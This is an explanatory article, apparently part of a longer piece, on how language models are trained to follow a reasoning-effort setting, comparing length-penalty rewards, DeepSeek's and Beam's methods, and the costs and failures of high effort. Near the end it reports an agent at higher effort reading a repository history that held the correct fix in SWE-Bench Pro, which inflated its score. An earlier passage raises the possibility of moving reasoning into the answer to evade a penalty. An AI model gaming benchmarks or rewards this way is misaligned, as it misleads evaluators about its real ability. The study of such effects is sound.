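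On one MATH-500 problem, the model used 1,183 tokens at 100% effort and 224 at 50%, so the percentage is not a share of the tokens used at full effort. Kleinman and colleagues therefore measured how many tokens the model used on 45 problems and relabelled the scale so that 50% would mean half the tokens used at full effort. The average error on new problems was 11%.

The team also argues that one effort level can suit tasks of very different difficulty. Students get about 12 minutes for an AIME problem and 3 for an AMC problem, so the team set the cost of each token in inverse proportion to these times. The best effort level was then similar across the tests, although the best number of tokens differed. But this assumes that a token on AIME costs a quarter as much as one on AMC. Someone who pays the same price for every token would probably want different effort levels for different tests.

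### Why an ordinary length penalty gave little control

Kleinman and colleagues also tried a simpler reward. They told a 1.5-billion-parameter model how many points a problem was worth, from 1 to 5, and charged less per token when the problem was worth more:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − (λ ÷ points) × tokens used

With λ at 0.0001, responses became shorter and more accurate than the original model's, but changing the points had no effect on length. With λ at 0.001, the points controlled length, but only within a narrow range. Responses averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens on every test, and accuracy fell considerably. The team's own reward controlled length with the same prompt wording, so the wording did not cause the weak control.

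The sizes of the deductions help explain this. For a correct answer of 3,000 tokens, the smaller penalty deducts 0.3 on a one-point problem and 0.06 on a five-point one, both small next to the reward of 1 for correctness. The larger penalty deducts 3 and 0.6, respectively. On one-point problems, a long correct answer therefore scores far below a short wrong one, which is the condition under which the shopping model stopped reasoning.

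GRPO probably made the smaller penalty even less effective. When every response in a group is correct, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ ÷ points, just as it cancelled α in L1-Exact, so a one-point and a five-point problem produce identical advantages. The division can't cancel effort in the team's main reward, because effort determines which responses succeed.

A third reward was zero for any response that exceeded a ceiling stated in the prompt, which was between 100 and 15,000 tokens. This also produced some control over length, but *e1* reports that relative effort gave control over a wider range earlier in training.

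### DeepSeek's reward

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 552-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek deployed in September 2026. Its system prompt starts with a line with the effort, a number from 1 to 100, and an explanation that higher values request more thorough reasoning. DeepSeek trained the setting on single answers and multi-turn agent tasks.

For each problem, the training program samples several responses at each of a few effort levels. It then subtracts a length penalty from each response's reward:

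penalty = min(C, k(b) × reasoning tokens ÷ L)

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b₀) ÷ τ)

Here b is the effort level, L is a reference length and C is the maximum penalty. The weight k(b) starts at k₀ for the lowest training level, b₀, and falls by 63% for every τ points of extra effort. DeepSeek doesn't give values for the constants.

The program compares each response only with others at the same effort level, by subtracting their mean reward from its own. If it used one mean for all levels, low-effort responses would tend to fall below it just because they lose more reward per token.

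The formula subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the weight k still affects the advantages when every answer is correct. Suppose two correct responses take 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, L is 10,000, and k is 0.6 at effort 25 and 0.134 at effort 100. Their advantages are ±0.06 at effort 25 and ±0.013 at effort 100. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would turn both pairs into ±1. The report's appendix mentions "subgroup reward normalization", which might mean further scaling, but the formula has none.

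The penalty is additive, but the cap can prevent a short wrong answer from outscoring a long correct one, provided C is smaller than the reward for correctness. But once the penalty reaches the cap, further tokens don't increase it.

The penalty also counts only reasoning tokens, so the model could reduce it by reasoning in its answer instead. But DeepSeek's published measurements count all output tokens, and that total also falls at lower effort, so the model did more than move its reasoning into the answer.

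### Why the preferred length rises in a straight line

DeepSeek chose an exponential weight because, under certain assumptions, it makes the best reasoning length rise linearly with effort. In the derivation, p(ℓ) is the chance of solving a single problem after ℓ reasoning tokens.

1. The expected reward is p(ℓ) − k(b) × ℓ ÷ L, as long as the penalty is below its cap.
2. It is highest where one more token adds as much to the chance of success as it costs: p′(ℓ) = k(b) ÷ L.
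3. Assume that the benefit of another token shrinks exponentially: p′(ℓ) = a × exp(−ℓ ÷ s). The constant a is the benefit of the first token, and s is the number of tokens over which the benefit falls by 63%.
4. Substitute both exponentials into step 2 and take logarithms: ln(a) − ℓ ÷ s = ln(k₀ ÷ L) − (b − b₀) ÷ τ.
5. Solve for the length:

ℓ = s × ln(a × L ÷ k₀) + (s ÷ τ) × (b − b₀)

The first term doesn't depend on effort, and the second adds s ÷ τ tokens per point of effort. Raising effort by τ points divides the penalty per token by 2.72, and the model has to reason for another s tokens before the benefit of continuing falls by the same factor.

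The table shows two invented problems. The model has a 90% chance of eventually solving each one, but s is 5,000 tokens for the easier problem and 20,000 for the harder one. The other constants, also invented, are k₀ = 0.6, L = 10,000, τ = 50 and b₀ = 25, and the cap is too high to affect the results.

| Effort | Weight k | Best length, easier problem | Chance of solving it | Best length, harder problem |
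|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 5,500 | 60% | 0 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 8,000 | 72% | 4,200 |
| 75 | 0.22 | 10,500 | 79% | 14,200 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 13,000 | 83% | 24,200 |

On the easier problem, every 25 points of effort add 2,500 tokens. If the weight instead fell in equal steps between the same two end values, the increases would be about 1,500, 2,150 and 3,850 tokens. Accuracy rises by 12 points over the first step and 4 over the last, because later tokens help less.

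The harder problem shows how the derivation can fail. At effort 25, the penalty for the first token is larger than the expected reward it adds, so not reasoning earns the highest reward, and the straight line begins only at a higher effort level. DeepSeek's derivation excludes such cases by assuming that the best length is above zero. The cap on the penalty might also prevent them in practice. If the penalty could not exceed 0.5, a very long attempt with nearly a 90% chance of success would still earn more than not reasoning.

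The exponential assumption is also doubtful for short traces on hard problems. In the JetBrains tests on AIME, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B gained 1.7 points per extra 1,000 tokens as the limit rose from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, 3.9 points from 8,000 to 16,000, and 1.7 points from 16,000 to 32,000. The gain per token rose before it fell, presumably because a few thousand tokens are seldom enough to complete a solution. The assumption fits better once the limit is long enough for most solutions to finish.

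DeepSeek presents the derivation as a local approximation and doesn't claim that measured lengths rise linearly. It notes that the effort instruction can also change how the model approaches a problem, and that agent tasks take different numbers of turns. It doesn't compare the exponential weight with any other schedule, so it is unclear how much that choice mattered.

### Results from effort 25 to 100

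DeepSeek tested the model on eight reasoning benchmarks and two sets of agent tasks, DeepSWE for software engineering and Terminal-Bench for command-line work. MathArena Apex, one of the eight reasoning benchmarks, contains very hard competition problems.

| Test | Accuracy at effort 25 | Accuracy at effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| MathArena Apex (one of the eight) | 25.3% | 65.6% |
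| DeepSWE | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% |

Token use grew by a factor of 2.0 to 3.1 on each reasoning benchmark. The average score rose by 9.2 points, but Apex alone accounts for 5.0 of them. The gain was 1.3 points on GPQA-Diamond and 2.6 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. A user with ordinary science or programming questions would therefore use at least twice as many tokens for very little improvement.

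The effort setting acts more like a multiplier on response length than a fixed number of extra tokens. From effort 25 to 100, the average response grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026 and from 29,100 to 86,100 on Apex. That is about 90 extra tokens per point of effort on AIME and 760 on Apex. Even at effort 25, the model used far more tokens on Apex than on AIME, so it did not give up on hard problems, although the simplified derivation would allow that.

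Measured lengths do not increase linearly with effort, however. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that effort levels between 60 and 80 achieve most of the maximum setting's accuracy with less than half its tokens. The maximum uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as effort 25, so a linear increase would have these levels using roughly 70% to 85% of the maximum's tokens. Much of the increase must therefore come near the top of the scale. On agent tasks, the last step to 100 made responses 1.6 to 1.8 times longer for marginal gains.

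The report's main text describes software engineering accuracy as rising monotonically with effort, but the results in the appendix contradict this. DeepSeek tested three scaffolds (the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions) on both sets of agent tasks. Token use rose with effort in all six combinations of scaffold and task set. Accuracy improved overall, but in most combinations it levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings.

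The scaffold can affect scores as much as the effort setting. At effort 100, DeepSWE scores ranged from 65.5% with one scaffold to 74.2% with another. That 8.7-point gap is slightly larger than the 8.2 points gained by raising effort from 25 to 100 with the best scaffold.

### API tiers and token limits

Most users choose an effort level by name. DeepSeek's API offers three tiers, "low", "high" and "max", which set the effort to 50, 75 and 100. All three are in the upper half of the scale, and none matches 25, the lowest setting DeepSeek tested.

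The same effort name can also mean different things in different software. According to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model, the open-source version sets "low", "high", "xhigh" and "max" to 25, 50, 75 and 100. So a request for "high" runs at 75 on DeepSeek's API and at 50 in vLLM, unless the user supplies the number. In the previous generation of models, the larger model treated a request for "low" as "high", according to *Thinking Mode* in DeepSeek's API documentation.

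No effort tier guarantees a particular number of tokens. The average response on Apex at effort 25 was more than twice as long as the average on AIME at effort 100. The training penalty only makes long reasoning less rewarding, and the effort setting doesn't stop a response at a particular length.

A user who needs a firm limit has to set one separately. According to vLLM, a small limit on the whole response can lead to an empty answer. Elastic Reasoning addresses this problem.

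### Separate models for separate modes

DeepSeek previously trained its effort levels as separate modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its June report on the previous generation, describes three: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. The team trained separate specialist models for these modes, varying the length penalty and context window. Think Max had a weaker length penalty and a longer context window, and the team also gave it a system prompt requiring maximum effort "with no shortcuts permitted".

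The team then combined these and other specialists into one model by distillation. The combined model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. Because the modes are trained separately, a length penalty for one can't directly shorten the reasoning of another, which seems to have happened in ThinkDial. But this approach needs a separate training run for each level and provides no levels in between. V4.1-Flash can use effort values that did not occur in its training.

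The table gives results for the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. HMMT is a mathematics competition, SimpleQA-Verified tests factual knowledge, and MCPAtlas tests the use of software tools.

| Test | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| MathArena Apex | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
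| MCPAtlas | 69.4% | 74.2% | 73.6% |

On most tests, turning reasoning on matters far more than raising it to the maximum. SimpleQA-Verified is an exception, with a gain of 11.7 points from High to Max. This is surprising because L1's results on MMLU suggested that extra reasoning seldom supplies a missing fact.

The scores don't isolate the effect of training. In the reasoning and knowledge tests, DeepSeek allowed a context of 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max. On mathematics, it also gave V4-Pro's Max mode a different prompt, written to encourage deeper reasoning.

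### Beam: effort as a rollout budget

Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that Reflection released in November 2026, was trained with both an effort setting and a hard token limit. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the effort level in the prompt sets a token budget for each rollout. The training software stops any rollout that reaches this budget and gives it no correctness reward. A linear length penalty also favours the shorter of two correct responses.

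In an invented example, one effort level allows 2,000 tokens, another allows 4,000, and each token lowers the reward by 0.0001. Rollout C, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens, scores 0.70 at the higher level. At the lower level, the software stops it at 2,000 tokens and it scores −0.20, slightly less than the wrong answer D, which scores −0.15 at both levels.

The JetBrains experiments treated unfinished rollouts the same way, which caused budget internalization. However, Beam varies the budget and signals it in the prompt, which is the remedy the JetBrains team suggested but did not test with several caps.

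Reinforcement learning extended the range of effort levels over which more reasoning improved Beam's score on DeepSWE. Late in training, Beam solved 35% of the tasks at an effort of 512, and the final version solved 41%. It also reached a similar score with fewer tokens than the model before reinforcement learning.

Beam could therefore still benefit from longer reasoning, at least within the range of its effort scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't include a version trained without varying budgets, which would show whether the effort signal was responsible. It also doesn't state how many tokens each effort level allows, so a user can't convert an effort level of 512 into a token limit.

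### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model that scores higher on average at higher effort may still fail some problems it could solve at lower effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight commercial and open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on AIME 2026, GPQA-Diamond, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

On Terminal-Bench, every model failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. At "xhigh" effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks that it had failed at "high", but it failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. On GPQA-Diamond, the model Inkling gained a net 16 questions when its effort was raised from low to medium. But at medium effort it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had answered correctly at least once at low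 effort.

Much of this may be chance, since each agent task ran only once per effort level. The team also examined DeepSWE results with four runs per task. They counted a task as lost only if the model had solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four runs at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between "high" and "xhigh".

Even with four runs at each effort level, a task can easily appear lost at the higher level by chance. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task at both levels, it will solve the task at least once at the lower level and never at the higher one about 18% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that tasks were lost at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. Their results are stronger evidence that a single high-effort run is unreliable than that extra reasoning does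 harm.

The training methods give no reason to expect a higher effort level to keep the successes of lower ones. DeepSeek's reward compares responses only within one effort level, so it has no term that favours this. Sun and colleagues make the same point about length-dependent rewards in general. They list several ways of training effort, including Inkling's per-token penalty, which varies with a continuous effort value, and Kimi K3's token budget for each problem.

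The extra cost of higher effort is clearer than the lost tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every level, raising effort from "low" to "xhigh" increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. The number of model calls nearly doubled, and each call reprocessed the task's growing history. For the model with the largest difference, the highest effort cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

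Switching reasoning off did not always save money either. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

Higher effort can also change how an agent finds its answer. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the files include a history that can contain the correct fix. When effort increased from low to "xhigh", the share of tasks in which GPT-5.6-sol read that fix rose from 15.9% to 75.0%, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the team removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both levels. The sample of 44 tasks is too small to rule out a real benefit from effort, but much of the apparent gain seems to have come from finding the existing fix.

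Instead of using a fixed effort level, Sun and colleagues tried starting at the lowest level and switching to the highest only if a reliable check showed that the first attempt was wrong. Compared with always using the highest level, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%, but it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's cost by 88%.

Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6% of DeepSWE tasks with two low-effort attempts, 76.8% with a low-effort attempt followed by a high-effort one, and 79.9% with two high-effort attempts. The mixed approach cost $3.80 per task, compared with $6.04 for two high-effort attempts, but it works only where answers can be checked externally. When the models instead chose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently beat random choice.
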